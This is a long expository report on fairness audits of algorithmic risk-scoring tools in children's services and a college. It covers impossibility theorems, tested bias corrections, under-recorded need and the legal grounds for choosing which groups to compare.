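Even a correction with sensible costs has to give something up. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a fair risk score might meet:

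- The scores are calibrated in each group, so a score of 30% means a 30% risk.
- Children with the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- Children without the outcome have the same average score in each group.

They proved that no score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of children with the outcome and *y* the average score of the others. The group's average score is *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, and calibration requires this to equal *p*. If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with base rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, subtracting one equation from the other gives

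(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*x* − *y*) = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

If the base rates differ, *x* − *y* must be 1, which is possible only if every child with the outcome scores 100% and every other child scores 0%.

The scores in the example above are calibrated. Older children who need help have an average score of 0.50 and other older children 0.33, while the averages for younger children are 0.37 and 0.24. Raising the younger children's two averages to match the older children's would give younger children an overall average of 0.38, although only 28% of them need help. Staff would overestimate the risk to younger children by ten percentage points.

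Chouldechova's theorem is the equivalent result for flags. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the base rates are 50% in one group and 30% in the other. With a 50% cut-off for both, the tool misses 28% of cases in the first group and 53% in the second, and its precision is 73% and 69%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 30% reduces its miss rate to 27% and also evens out the false positive rates, but the precision of flags in that group falls to about 54%.

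A council that cares only about missed cases can keep accurate scores and still equalise the FNR by using a different cut-off for each group. A flag then stands for a lower risk in one group than in the other, and staff who don't know this will misread it.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

*Fairness Theatre* tested what a college can do if it buys a model that it can't inspect or retrain. The researchers trained a replica on half of 168,550 student records, used a quarter to calibrate its scores and set up six corrections, and tested the results on the remaining 42,138 students. None of the corrections could alter the replica. Five used only its scores, students' groups and, where necessary, past outcomes, and the sixth also used the college's other data on students.

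The team planned to test seven methods but dropped one because it worked only for two groups at a time. Even comparing just domestic and international students would have taken months of computing.

Each run corrected for one characteristic. The table gives the share of unsuccessful students whom the model missed (the published false positive rate).

| Method and what it does | Women | Men | Under 25 | Domestic | International |
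|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GetFair: finds one new cut-off for everyone | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Decoupled classifiers: adjust scores separately in each group | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Reject option: changes uncertain predictions according to group | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Modification with bias scores: reverses predictions that it rates as most biased | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
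| Bias mitigation: changes predictions that seem to depend on the student's group | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction: predicts success for about half of each group | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The decoupled classifiers changed 23 predictions in the age run and none in the others. With GetFair's new cut-off, the model flagged fewer people, so it missed more women and more men, and the gap between them stayed the same.

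Modification with bias scores nearly closed the gap between the shares of successful women and successful men whom the model correctly left unflagged, but it did so by taking thousands of students off the list. In a group of 1,000 women, the published rates imply that about 217 did not succeed, and the number of these the model missed rises from about 122 to about 182. In a group of 1,000 men, the number missed rises from about 125 to about 225. A dashboard with only the corrected measure would show an improvement. The researchers call corrections "fairness theatre" when they improve such a measure but leave students with the same errors or worse ones.

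Group-balanced conformal prediction missed far fewer students, but it flagged half the college, while the researchers put the advisers' capacity at 8–25% of students. In their example of 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The list also included about four in ten of the women who would have succeeded anyway.

The reject option lowered the share of cases missed among women, men, under-25s and domestic students by five to seven percentage points, also by flagging more people. The share of men flagged rose from 23% to 28%. Misses fell equally among women and men, so the gap in missed cases between them didn't change.

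### How two methods pushed the wrong way

The reject option and bias mitigation both require one group to be treated as disadvantaged, and in the researchers' versions this was the smallest group. There were fewer international students than domestic students, so both methods gave international students the "favourable" prediction, success. But the model was already predicting success for 92% of international students, compared with 76% of domestic students, so the researchers conclude that the two methods favoured the group that was already ahead.

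The model missed 56% of the international students who did not succeed, compared with 44% of the domestic students who did not. Choosing the smaller group, international students, happened to pick the students whom the model missed more often. A wrong prediction of success puts a struggling student at a disadvantage, because it removes the prompt for an adviser to call.

Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. This removed almost half of the flagged international students from the list. The published rates imply that about four in five of the 706 did not succeed. The result was the same in each of 20 runs with different random starting points.

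The researchers then reran both methods with the disadvantaged group defined as the one with the lower rate of predicted success. The reject option now favoured domestic students and cut the gap in predicted success from 16 points to 9, but it missed 50% of unsuccessful domestic students instead of 44%. Bias mitigation made no changes. Before using any such method, a college would need to decide whether being flagged helps or harms a student.

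Small groups gained little from any of the corrections. The test set contained 42 students of "unknown gender", a category that combines non-binary students with those whose gender was missing from the records. The published rates are consistent with 24 of the 42 not succeeding. The model missed 7 of these 24 before the reject option was applied. It missed 10 afterwards because the method treated the group as disadvantaged and predicted success for more of its members.

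### Corrections that fail on later data

A correction that works on one set of records may not work on another. Bo, Hu and colleagues (*Failing on Bias Mitigation*, 2026) trained models on public data from Bristol City Council to predict crime rates in wards, the areas that elect councillors. The data describe neighbourhoods rather than children, but they include measures that children's tools also use, such as rates of free school meals. The researchers compared prediction errors in wards with high and low shares of particular ethnic and religious groups, then tried four corrections that rebalance or alter the training data.

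A correction counted as effective if it reduced the gap in errors by more than 25%. In tests on a random fifth of the data, 6 of the 64 reported combinations of model, method and group passed. A council using the tool would have to predict later cases from earlier data. In tests that did this, training on 2016–2021 and testing on 2022, only 3 of the 64 passed. Some corrections widened the gap.

Bo and colleagues attribute this mostly to changes in the data over time. The distributions of 58% of the features changed significantly between 2016 and 2022. The government changed the eligibility rules for free school meals in 2018, lockdowns reduced recorded crime, and the ethnicity figures came from a census held once a decade. The gaps also persisted after the researchers removed race and religion from the inputs, since other features carried the same information. They studied one city and only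 a small number of areas, so the pass rates may not apply elsewhere. But the problem applies to any council that uses old records to set separate cut-offs, including Leicestershire, whose data ran from 2019 to 2022 and so covered the pandemic.

### The case for correcting

The strongest example in favour comes from child welfare in Oregon. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* describes a model that estimates the risk that a child's return from care to the family will break down within a year. Before correction, Black children whose return would succeed had a 34% chance of an above-average risk score, compared with 21% for a combined group of Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian children whose return would succeed.

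The state's researchers set separate cut-offs for four racial and ethnic groups, with a penalty for each score this changed. A working group that included caseworkers, foster parents and young people who had been in care chose the fairness measure. The working group refused to let a lottery decide any child's score, so the researchers accepted approximate equality between the groups.

At the high-risk cut-off, the correction raised the ratio of the lowest group error rate to the highest from 0.59 to 0.87. Fewer than 5% of scores changed, and overall accuracy stayed at 83%. The scores became less well calibrated across groups, as the theorem implies. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers set and tested the cut-offs on the same data.

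The researchers also answer the objection that using different cut-offs for different groups is itself unfair. They argue that methods which claim to even out results while treating everyone alike still treat groups differently, but less openly. They add that using an uncorrected tool is already a choice between kinds of fairness, because a single cut-off gives one group more errors than another. This argument is strongest when a gap comes from thin records or a poor label, because a single cut-off then disadvantages children for what the agency failed to record.

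Groups' FNRs don't have to be exactly equal either. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) proposes minimising total harm from errors while keeping the difference between groups' FNRs within a tolerance. In the example of older and younger children, a tolerance of 20 percentage points would require a much smaller change than exact equality.

### The objection to levelling down

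Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many corrections achieve equality by making the better-served group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. In their example, a lung cancer tool misses cancer in more Black patients than white patients. The developers can flag more Black patients whose scores are uncertain, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by relabelling some white patients from high to low risk. Relabelling finds no additional cancers in Black patients and leaves some white patients with undiagnosed cancer.

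They explain that software tends to do this because changing the uncertain cases in both groups loses the least accuracy. A method that looks for the most accurate way to make two numbers equal will therefore raise one and lower the other. When they ran the exponentiated gradient method on a standard dataset with an equal-recall requirement, recall rose for women and fell for men. Readers can't see the fall for men in a report that gives only the difference between the groups.

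Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise losses to one group that do nothing for the other. Their objection applies fully to the second row of the table of older and younger children, where 129 older children lose help and no younger child gains any. It applies less clearly to the third row, where the number of places is fixed and each older child who comes off the list makes room for a younger one. That correction reaches 29 more younger children in need and 87 fewer older children in need. A council could defend it if it thought that the younger children stood to lose much more from being missed, but it would have to make that argument openly.

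A proposed alternative to evening out missed cases is to set a minimum rate for every group. A council might require the tool to find at least 70% of the children in need in each group, and change nothing for groups that already meet this level. This rule never requires a group's recall to fall, though meeting it may take more places.

### Changing the cut-off, the capacity or the label

As with the Welsh models, lowering the cut-off for everyone can reduce missed cases far more than evening out the rates between groups. In Oregon, the high-risk cut-off missed 75% of the returns that later broke down, both before and after the fairness correction. The next cut-off down missed 38%, or 37% after correction. Using the lower cut-off also raised the false positive rate from 5% to 27%, so it makes sense only if being flagged brings families support and does them little harm.

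With extra places, a council can equalise the FNR without levelling down. In the example, a council that increased its places from 700 to 1,150 would find 90 more children in need whichever 450 lower-risk children it added, because each has a 20% risk. If it gave all the new places to younger children, the FNR would be 25% in both groups and no older child would lose a place. *Fairness Theatre* cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that, where resources are scarce, expanding capacity can bring greater benefits than choosing more accurately whom to help.

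Neither change will help much if the label is wrong, because every correction evens out errors measured against the recorded outcome. Suppose 100 boys and 100 girls need help, but the records include all of the boys and only 60 of the girls. A corrected tool misses 20% of the recorded cases in both groups, or 20 boys and 12 girls. If it also misses 28 of the 40 girls whose need nobody recorded, it misses 40 girls in total, twice the number of boys, even though the audited rates are equal. Better labels would reveal that gap, and separate cut-offs could then close it. The college in Ontario could start by separating students who transferred elsewhere from those who dropped out.

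## Area deprivation and the children missing from the records

An auditor can count a missed case only if somebody recorded that the child had the outcome. The Leicestershire audit therefore leaves out children whom nobody referred, and the Welsh audit counts children as healthy if nobody noticed their problems.

Suppose two areas each have 100 children in need. The council has recorded that need for 80 children in area A and 50 in area B, and its tool flags 60 of the 80 and 35 of the 50.

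| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Children in need | 100 | 100 |
| Children whose need the council recorded | 80 | 50 |
| Of these, children whom the tool flagged | 60 | 35 |
| Measured FNR | 20 / 80 = 25% | 15 / 50 = 30% |
| True FNR | 40 / 100 = 40% | 65 / 100 = 65% |

The auditor sees a gap of five percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The real gap is 25 points. The two rates are linked by

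true FNR = 1 − (share of need recorded) × (measured recall),

which gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.40 for area A and 1 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65 for area B.

The formula assumes that the tool flags no children with unrecorded need. That is right for a tool that scores only children the council already knows, but a tool that scores everyone would flag some of them. If it flagged them half as often as children with recorded need, the true FNRs would be about 33% and 48%, and the audit would count each of these correct flags as a false alarm.

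Under-recording distorts a comparison much less when it is equal across areas. If the council had recorded 80% of the need in both areas, the true rates would be 40% and 44%, in the same order as the measured ones. Uneven recording can reverse the order. If the tool had flagged 40 of the 50 recorded children in area B, the measured FNR there would be 20%, lower than in area A, but the true rate would be 60%.

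### The Leicestershire children nobody referred

Lima Neto and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of their study. They call the 23,420 young people nobody had referred for assessment a "blind spot", because some of them possibly should have been referred.

The effect on the results could be large. About 4,750 children in the file had received Early Help support, and the support model missed 17% of such children in the test set. Nobody knows what percentage of the 23,420 needed the same support, but if 5% did, there would be about 1,170 more missed cases and the FNR would be 33%. If 10% did, it would be 44%.

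The comparison by area deprivation is even more fragile. The support model missed 15.9% of recorded cases in IDACI class 5 and 18.8% in class 1, but if the council's records of need were just 4% less complete in class 5, the model would have missed a larger share of all cases there than in class 1.

The researchers suggest that the model might one day help to find children in need whom nobody has referred, though they say this would need careful thought. This would be hard for the model, which flagged 72% of the children in the test set. The same share of the 23,420 would be almost 17,000 children. The model was also trained only to distinguish children who got support from other referred children, which may be of little use for finding children in need among the many who have never worried anyone.

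### Who gets into the records

*Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (Keddell, 2019), a paper from the University of Otago in New Zealand, argues that unreported abuse undermines most statistical tests of fairness in child protection. A model needs data that represent the whole population, but child protection records represent the families that someone reported. Keddell accepts that this would matter less if unreported abuse were spread evenly, because the recorded cases would then be a fair sample.

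Keddell's evidence that under-recording is uneven includes a study that compared what detained young people said about abuse with their court records. The last column of the table applies the formula above to an imaginary tool that misses 25% of recorded cases in every group.

| Group | Reported abuse | Had a court record of abuse | Share recorded | True FNR of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 12% | 14% | 90% |
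| Hispanic | 79% | 7% | 9% | 93% |
| African American | 83% | 19% | 23% | 83% |

An auditor with only the court records would find identical miss rates. In the same study, among young people who had experienced abuse, girls were more likely than boys to have a record of it, so an audit by gender would undercount the missed cases among boys. But detained young people are an unusual group, and the proportions may be very different for other children.

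For a general population, Keddell compares two New Zealand studies. In one, child protection staff had confirmed abuse in 10% of a cohort born in 1998. The other, a long-running study of different New Zealanders, judged that 10% had definitely experienced abuse and a further 27% probably had. If none of the probable cases were real, the official records could be complete. If all of them were, the records would cover only 27% of abuse, and a tool with a measured false negative rate of 25% would have a true rate of 80%.

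Local practice also affects the label. In another New Zealand study, the office that handled a case was the fourth most predictive of 15 variables for whether staff confirmed abuse, even after the researchers controlled for the others. A model trained on such decisions partly reflects each office's practices, as the Danish model must reflect those of the councils.

New data may not correct the mistake, because of the self-validation that Hansen and colleagues described in Denmark. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff see a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. An evaluation there counted a closure as right, and the child as safe, if nobody referred the child again within six months. By this measure, 73.9% of closures were right before the county introduced the tool and 72.3% afterwards.

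Keddell concludes that the error rates for real abuse are "fundamentally unknown". That is true of any audit that uses only agency records, but the studies of self-reported abuse show that an auditor with another source could estimate these rates. Keddell also grants that human decisions have many of the same biases, so this argument alone is not a reason to prefer staff judgement to a tool.

### How intervention rises with neighbourhood deprivation

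An audit by deprivation needs to check whether records of need are equally complete in rich and poor areas. The most detailed British evidence comes from the Child Welfare Inequalities Project, led by Paul Bywaters. The researchers collected records of over 35,000 children in the four UK countries who, on a single day in 2015, were in care or on a child protection plan or register. Councils put children on a plan when they judge them to be suffering significant harm or at risk of it. The team linked each child to the deprivation score of the family's neighbourhood.

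*Inequalities in English child protection practice under austerity* (Bywaters, Brady and colleagues, 2018) found that, in a sample of 18 English councils, one child in 36 in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods was in care or on a child protection plan, compared with one in 426 in the least deprived tenth. The rate of children in care rose from 15 per 10,000 in the least deprived tenth to 34 in the middle and 159 in the most deprived. This rate increased by about a third with each step up in deprivation, and by about three-fifths at the last step.

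In the project's final report, *The Child Welfare Inequalities Project* (Bywaters, 2020), under-fives in the most deprived areas were 6.1 times as likely to be in care or on a plan as those in the least deprived, but for 15- to 17-year-olds the ratio was 3.7. So if the records are less complete in some areas than others, the effect on an audit could differ between the two age groups. Differences by gender were small, with boys making up about 55% of children in care and 51% of those on plans.

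Care rates in England have risen since then. The Department for Education's *Children looked after in England including adoptions* (2026) reports 82,910 children in care on 31 March 2026, or 69 per 10,000, compared with about 60 per 10,000 in 2015. Rates still differ widely between councils, from about 27 to 184 per 10,000 in 2025, according to a Centre for Care briefing (2026). The North East had the highest regional rate, about 111, while London, the East of England and the South East had rates of 48 to 55.

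### The inverse intervention law

More deprived councils have more children in care overall. But among equally deprived neighbourhoods, Bywaters and colleagues found higher rates of children in care in the better-off councils. They call this statistical pattern the inverse intervention law. The table gives children in care per 10,000 in 2015, by fifths of neighbourhood deprivation.

| Neighbourhoods | Six less deprived councils | Seven more deprived councils |
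|---|---|---|
| Least deprived fifth | 15 | 11 |
| Second | 27 | 17 |
| Third | 43 | 32 |
| Fourth | 81 | 54 |
| Most deprived fifth | 165 | 105 |
| All neighbourhoods | 40 | 73 |

The last row reverses the others because 53% of children in the more deprived councils lived in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, compared with 5% in the less deprived councils. If the more deprived councils had taken children into care at the less deprived councils' rates in each fifth of neighbourhoods, their overall rate would have been about 113 instead of 73.

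If the better-off councils' rates reflect the real level of need, the poorer councils recorded only about 65% of it. A tool that missed 25% of recorded cases everywhere would then miss about half of the children in need in the poorer councils. If the poorer councils' rates are right instead, about a third of the children in care in the better-off councils did not need to be there, and the audit would wrongly count them as missed cases if the tool did not flag them.

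In *Untangling Child Welfare Inequalities and the 'Inverse Intervention Law' in England*, Webb, Bywaters and colleagues (2020) tested whether rates rise more steeply with deprivation in better-off councils. Their statistical model allowed for ethnicity, education, unemployment and how close neighbourhoods are to one another. For children in care, the rise was steeper in better-off councils. When the share of neighbourhood residents on low incomes rose by about ten percentage points, the rate rose by 94% in less deprived councils and 49% in more deprived ones. This comparison doesn't show whether better-off councils have higher rates at each level of deprivation.

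The result was not significant for child protection plans, and for children in care it appeared only when the model also included income inequality within each council. Rates rose more steeply in unequal councils, and Webb and colleagues found that this effect and the inverse intervention law tended to hide each other. Eighteen councils is a small sample for estimating both effects. The project did not find the law in Wales, where councils differ less in deprivation, and a New Zealand replication found limited evidence for it. The higher rates in the table therefore describe the English sample well, but the steeper gradient is less certain.

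### More need or more scrutiny

Intervention rates rise with deprivation, which could mean that poorer children need more protection or that agencies watch their families more closely. Bywaters describes the rates as the product of "demand", meaning the conditions in which families live, and "supply", meaning how services respond. Both probably contribute. Closer scrutiny would make the records more complete in poor areas, so an audit would understate the misses among better-off children. Tighter rationing in poor councils would instead lead it to understate the misses among poorer children.

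The evidence for greater need includes several American natural experiments and similar studies, which found that income alone substantially affected rates of abuse and neglect. The gradient also appears in all four UK countries and at every level of deprivation, much like the gradient in life expectancy, so the practices of a few councils are unlikely to explain it.

Bywaters reports that other professionals and agencies make about 90% of referrals and that very few families refer themselves, so the records depend on who comes into contact with teachers, police and health staff. Social workers in all eight areas that the team visited described affluent families as the hardest to work with, because they could challenge decisions and threaten complaints. Keddell cites a study in which adults with histories of childhood abuse were officially reported for maltreating their own children more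 often than similar adults without such histories, although they did not themselves report more physical or sexual abuse of their children.

Need alone does not easily explain why Northern Ireland, the most deprived of the four UK countries, had the lowest rate of children in foster or residential care with strangers, at 35 per 10,000 compared with 52 in England. Within England, two councils in the sample prioritised different age groups. In a northern council, about one under-five in 20 was receiving some form of social care, compared with one in 50 in an inner London council, but the London council had the higher rate among over-15s. Bywaters thinks service culture is a likelier explanation than local need. If so, a model trained in the northern council would learn to flag young children and one trained in the London council would learn to flag teenagers, and each might pass an audit against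 its own council's records.

The inverse intervention law probably has more to do with money than attitudes, since the team found similar attitudes to poverty in rich and poor councils. In 2014–15, the most deprived third of English councils spent 55% more per child on children's services than the least deprived third. At the better-off councils' rates, the poorer councils in the sample would have had 2.8 times as many children in care per head. The spending gap had narrowed since 2010–11, because the most deprived councils had cut spending per child by 21% and the least deprived by 7%.

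The evidence supports the idea that poorer councils leave more need unmet, but it does not show that better-off councils intervened at the right level. A study of all English councils, published by the Nuffield Foundation (2021), found that repeat referrals and repeat protection plans were most common in affluent councils after adjusting for deprivation. It found no evidence that a steeper gradient led to better outcomes for children.

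Staff opinion does not settle the question either. In September 2026, ExChange Wales' *Exploring Ethnic Inequalities in Children's Social Care* summarised a survey of 244 UK child protection professionals in which around 90% agreed that poverty contributes to higher referral rates. That finding is consistent with either explanation.

### What an area index leaves out

The project, like the English audits, had to use neighbourhood deprivation in place of a family's own circumstances. Bywaters notes that nobody had tested whether families in contact with children's social care are typical of their neighbourhoods.

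Webb and colleagues' figures give an idea of how many poor families an area measure misclassifies. They estimate that 14.5% of residents are income-deprived in an average English neighbourhood, 24.5% in a fairly deprived one and 4.6% in a fairly well-off one. If a district had equal numbers of people in each kind of neighbourhood, 44% of its income-deprived residents would live outside the deprived ones. About 45% of the children in care or on protection plans came from outside the most deprived fifth of areas, and an audit by area cannot show whether these children were poor.

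The Index of Multiple Deprivation, which Bywaters and colleagues used for England, also differs from IDACI because it includes health, crime, housing and education as well as income. The choice of index can change the result a lot. In the project's UK-wide ranking, the rate of foster and residential care in Wales was 165 per 10,000 in the most deprived tenth of areas and 7 in the least deprived, a ratio of about 24. Cardiff University's *UK-wide study shows huge postcode disparity in proportion of children in care* (2017) gave a ratio of 16, probably because it used a different ranking or definition of care. Only about 1% of Welsh children lived in the UK's least deprived tenth of areas, so the rate of 7 per 10,000 represents about four children.

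Indices also go out of date. A new edition appeared while Bywaters and colleagues were recruiting councils, and some of the councils moved between the middle and most deprived groups. An index cannot identify a family that lost its income last month. A foster child's current address can be misleading, because the foster carers' neighbourhood may be much better off than the parents'. The project avoided this by using the address from which each child entered care.

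Eligibility for free school meals is recorded for individual children. According to Safeguarding Network's *Outcomes for children in need, including children looked after by local authorities* (2026), 62.9% of pupils classed as children in need were eligible, compared with 25.7% of all pupils. Eligible pupils were therefore about 4.9 times as likely as others to be classed as in need. Auditors could compare missed cases by eligibility within each type of area to find out whether a tool misses poor children in well-off neighbourhoods. But the measure splits families into only two groups and does not cover most children below school age, for whom the gradient is steepest.

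### Ways to estimate unseen need

Auditors can begin without new data by stating how uneven the records would have to be to reverse a result, as in the Leicestershire calculation. To estimate how many cases the records miss, they need a source that does not depend on the agency's own decisions.

With linked health records, an auditor could score every child in an area, including those unknown to social workers, and check how many of the children later admitted to hospital with injuries had been flagged by the tool. Researchers in New Zealand have tested whether scores from models trained on child protection data also predict hospital admissions and deaths from maltreatment. In England, Webb and colleagues found no linked data on children unknown to children's services, though Wales already links health and social care records in the SAIL Databank. But hospital records would show few cases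 of neglect, and poorer children may have more accidental injuries.

A tool can still perform badly when it predicts a harm that the agency's own decisions don't determine. One American product estimated children's risk of death or severe injury within two years. In Chicago, it gave more than 4,000 children a risk of at least 90% but missed children who did come to serious harm, and the authorities stopped using it.

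Researchers could survey a random sample of families or young people about their needs and, with their consent, compare the answers with the tool's scores. If the tool actually missed 40% of children in need in one area and 65% in another, the survey would need about 63 children in need in each area to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If 5% of children are in need, researchers would have to survey about 1,250 per area. Detecting a gap of ten points would take nearly 8,000 per area. Young children cannot answer for themselves, and parents may conceal abuse. Bywaters adds that existing surveys of children's wellbeing usually leave out children in contact with services or include too few of them.

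A council could offer a random sample of unreferred children an assessment by staff who have not seen their risk scores. If Leicestershire assessed 500 of its 23,420 unreferred children and found 25 in need of support, it would estimate that about 1,170 need support, with a 95% interval of roughly 720 to 1,620. Sampling rich and poor areas separately would show whether unrecorded need differs between them. In child protection, staff could investigate a small random share of the reports they would normally close. Audits would then not have to assume that a child whom nobody reports again is safe.

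**Overlapping lists.** Suppose schools identify 60 children in need in a town, doctors identify 50, and 20 are on both lists. Schools therefore found 40% of the children doctors identified. If the lists are independent, the schools' 60 are probably about 40% of all children in need, which would make the total about 150. The two lists contain 90 different children, so about 60 are on neither. The estimate will be too low if teachers and doctors tell each other about the same families, because that increases the overlap, or if some families avoid both services.

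All of these methods except the overlapping lists would collect or link information about families who have given no cause for concern, and even the lists would need schools and doctors to share names. Keddell warns that attempts to improve the data can increase surveillance of the families already most exposed to it. After Chicago dropped its tool, one proposal was to stop deleting records of unconfirmed allegations so that a future model could be trained on them. Some American states delete such records to protect families from prejudice in later investigations.

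## How auditors choose which groups to compare

An audit can only find gaps between the groups that auditors choose to compare. Auditors of children's tools have chosen quite different groups, and only the Leicestershire team compared gender, age and area deprivation together.

| Audit | Groups compared | Ground for the choice | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicestershire, 2023 | Gender, area deprivation, age, past attendance | None stated for gender and deprivation. Age and attendance differed between children with different outcomes | First language (29% of values missing). Separate ethnic minority groups (too few children). "Other" gender (0.4% of records) |
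| Denmark, 2024 | Age | It was in the formula, and the auditors regarded it as legally protected | Gender (not in the formula) |
| Latin American alert system, 2019–20 | Age, nationality, indigenous status, parents on record, relatives known to the agency | None stated | Girls and boys |
| Wales, 2025 | Gender, ethnicity | The team considered them salient | Age, deprivation |
| Ontario college, 2026 | Gender, age, residency | The college recorded them | Race and disability (no data). First in family to attend college (known for 47%) |
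| Allegheny County, US, 2022–23 | Race, disability | Civil rights law, and the harm of a needless investigation | Gender, area deprivation |

### What the law covers

Britain's *Equality Act 2010* protects nine characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, pregnancy, race, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Sex is straightforward for an auditor, but the protection for age has wide exceptions for children.

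Section 28 of the Equality Act 2010 gives under-18s no protection from age discrimination in services and public functions, and section 84 leaves age out of the rules for schools. A toddler in Leicester given a low risk score because of their age would have no age discrimination claim under these rules, although Hansen and colleagues called the same treatment in Denmark discrimination.

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider equality in their work, and age is one of the characteristics it covers. Schedule 18 removes age from this duty for school education, services to pupils in schools and some children's homes. A council that scores families for Early Help therefore probably has a legal reason to compare age groups, but a school that scores its own pupils does not.

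The exceptions also affect which corrections are lawful. A council could probably set a lower cut-off for toddlers than for teenagers without breaching the rules on age discrimination in services, since those rules protect neither group. A lower cut-off for girls than for boys is riskier, because it treats children differently based on their sex. The general duty in section 149 is no defence. Complying with it may mean treating some people more favourably, but the duty does not permit anything the Act otherwise prohibits.

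Deprivation is not a protected characteristic. It is covered by a separate socio-economic duty in section 1 of the Act, which requires certain authorities to consider how to reduce inequalities of outcome when they make strategic decisions. Scottish councils have had this duty since April 2018 and Welsh councils since 31 March 2021. England still did not have it in October 2026, according to *Labour has a chance to make the socio-economic duty mean something* (Firth, 2026), an article by a campaigner at the human rights group Just Fair. A month earlier, the government had announced in *Time to end class squeamishness* (Office for Equality and Opportunity, 2026) that introducing the duty would be an early priority for its new Class Unit.

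Buying or building a risk tool is arguably a strategic decision, though a decision about one child is not. A Welsh council that adopted the mental health models would therefore have reason to check how well they work for poorer children, which Crowley and colleagues did not do. English bodies can follow the duty voluntarily. Merseyside Fire and Rescue Service did so in 2021 and realised that poorer applicants were less likely to have the driving licence it required. Firth reports that dropping the requirement and offering bursaries for licences brought 195 extra applications in 2022, 48% of them from the most deprived tenth of areas. An English council could likewise choose to add area deprivation to its audits.

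European Union law mainly affects which data auditors can get. Data protection rules restrict the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health. The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The European Commission proposed extending this permission to everyone who provides or uses an AI system, with safeguards, according to a Council of the EU document. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked that such data be used only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, the National Law Review reported. An amending regulation widened the permission. It was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force. The regulation also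 postponed the obligations on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

The change makes little difference for gender, age and neighbourhood deprivation, because none of them is a special category. The Danish auditors lacked the children's records rather than permission of this kind.

### Race and disability in Allegheny County

American audits of child protection tools compare a different set of groups. The most closely studied tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, has scored reports to the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, since 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared Black and white children. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff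 making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues (2023) looked at disability as well as race in *The Devil is in the Details*, a study from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They objected, among other things, to the use of behavioural health records as predictors, which can raise the scores of families with a disabled member. The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining similar concerns.

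American auditors choose which groups to compare partly because of the law. Agencies that take federal money may not discriminate by race, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers public services. The choice also depends on what happens after a family is flagged. In Allegheny County a high score makes an investigation more likely, so auditors there mostly check which families the tool flags too readily. Where a flag leads to an offer of help, auditors look for missed cases instead. The largest gaps in those audits have tended to be by age, which plays little part in the Allegheny debate.

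American auditors also consider whose characteristics to compare, a question English and Welsh auditors leave out. The disabled person in an Allegheny case is often a parent. Leicestershire's auditors compared only characteristics of the child or the child's neighbourhood. They did not compare disabled children with others, although their data recorded which children had special educational needs support.

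### What the records hold

Auditors can compare groups only by what is in the records. Lima Neto and colleagues dropped first language because the values were missing for 29% of children, more than 4,000 in all. That is a sensible reason not to compare English speakers with others, but they could still have compared children with and without a recorded language. Galdon Clavell and Magaard made a similar comparison in the Latin American audit and found that children with no mother on record were far less likely to be flagged. A missing value may mean that a family has had little contact with services, which is a reason to expect missed cases.

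Ethnicity was complete enough to use, but some groups were small, so the team merged them into "non-white" and found similar performance for the two remaining groups. Merging can produce that result by averaging out differences between the merged groups. Suppose a tool misses 12 of 20 Black children in need and 8 of 80 Asian children in need. It misses 20% of the merged group, so if it also misses 20% of white children in need, the audit shows no gap. An auditor with 20 Black children can't say much about them with confidence, but can print "12 of 20", which shows both the rate and the size of the group.

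Convenience is also part of why auditors compare children by area deprivation. The Leicestershire data recorded whether each child was eligible for free school meals, which is a closer measure of family income than the neighbourhood index. The team used eligibility as an input to the models, but the audit compared children by neighbourhood deprivation instead.

### What the model uses, and what it leaves out

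In the Danish audit, Hansen and colleagues used the tool's formula to choose which groups to compare. They tested age because it had a large weight. This is a good way to find a feature that drives the scores directly, and it needs no records.

A tool's formula doesn't show the effect of features it leaves out, but an auditor can sometimes put a limit on their effect. Gender is not among the nine features in the Danish tool, but a report that a child committed a crime adds 0.0601 to the sum. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of reports about boys and 4% of reports about girls concern a crime by the child. From this feature alone, the average sum for boys would be 0.06 × 0.0601 = 0.0036 higher, equivalent to about four months of age. If the other features were spread evenly between boys and girls, their average sums would be almost the same. A council could quickly look up the real proportions.

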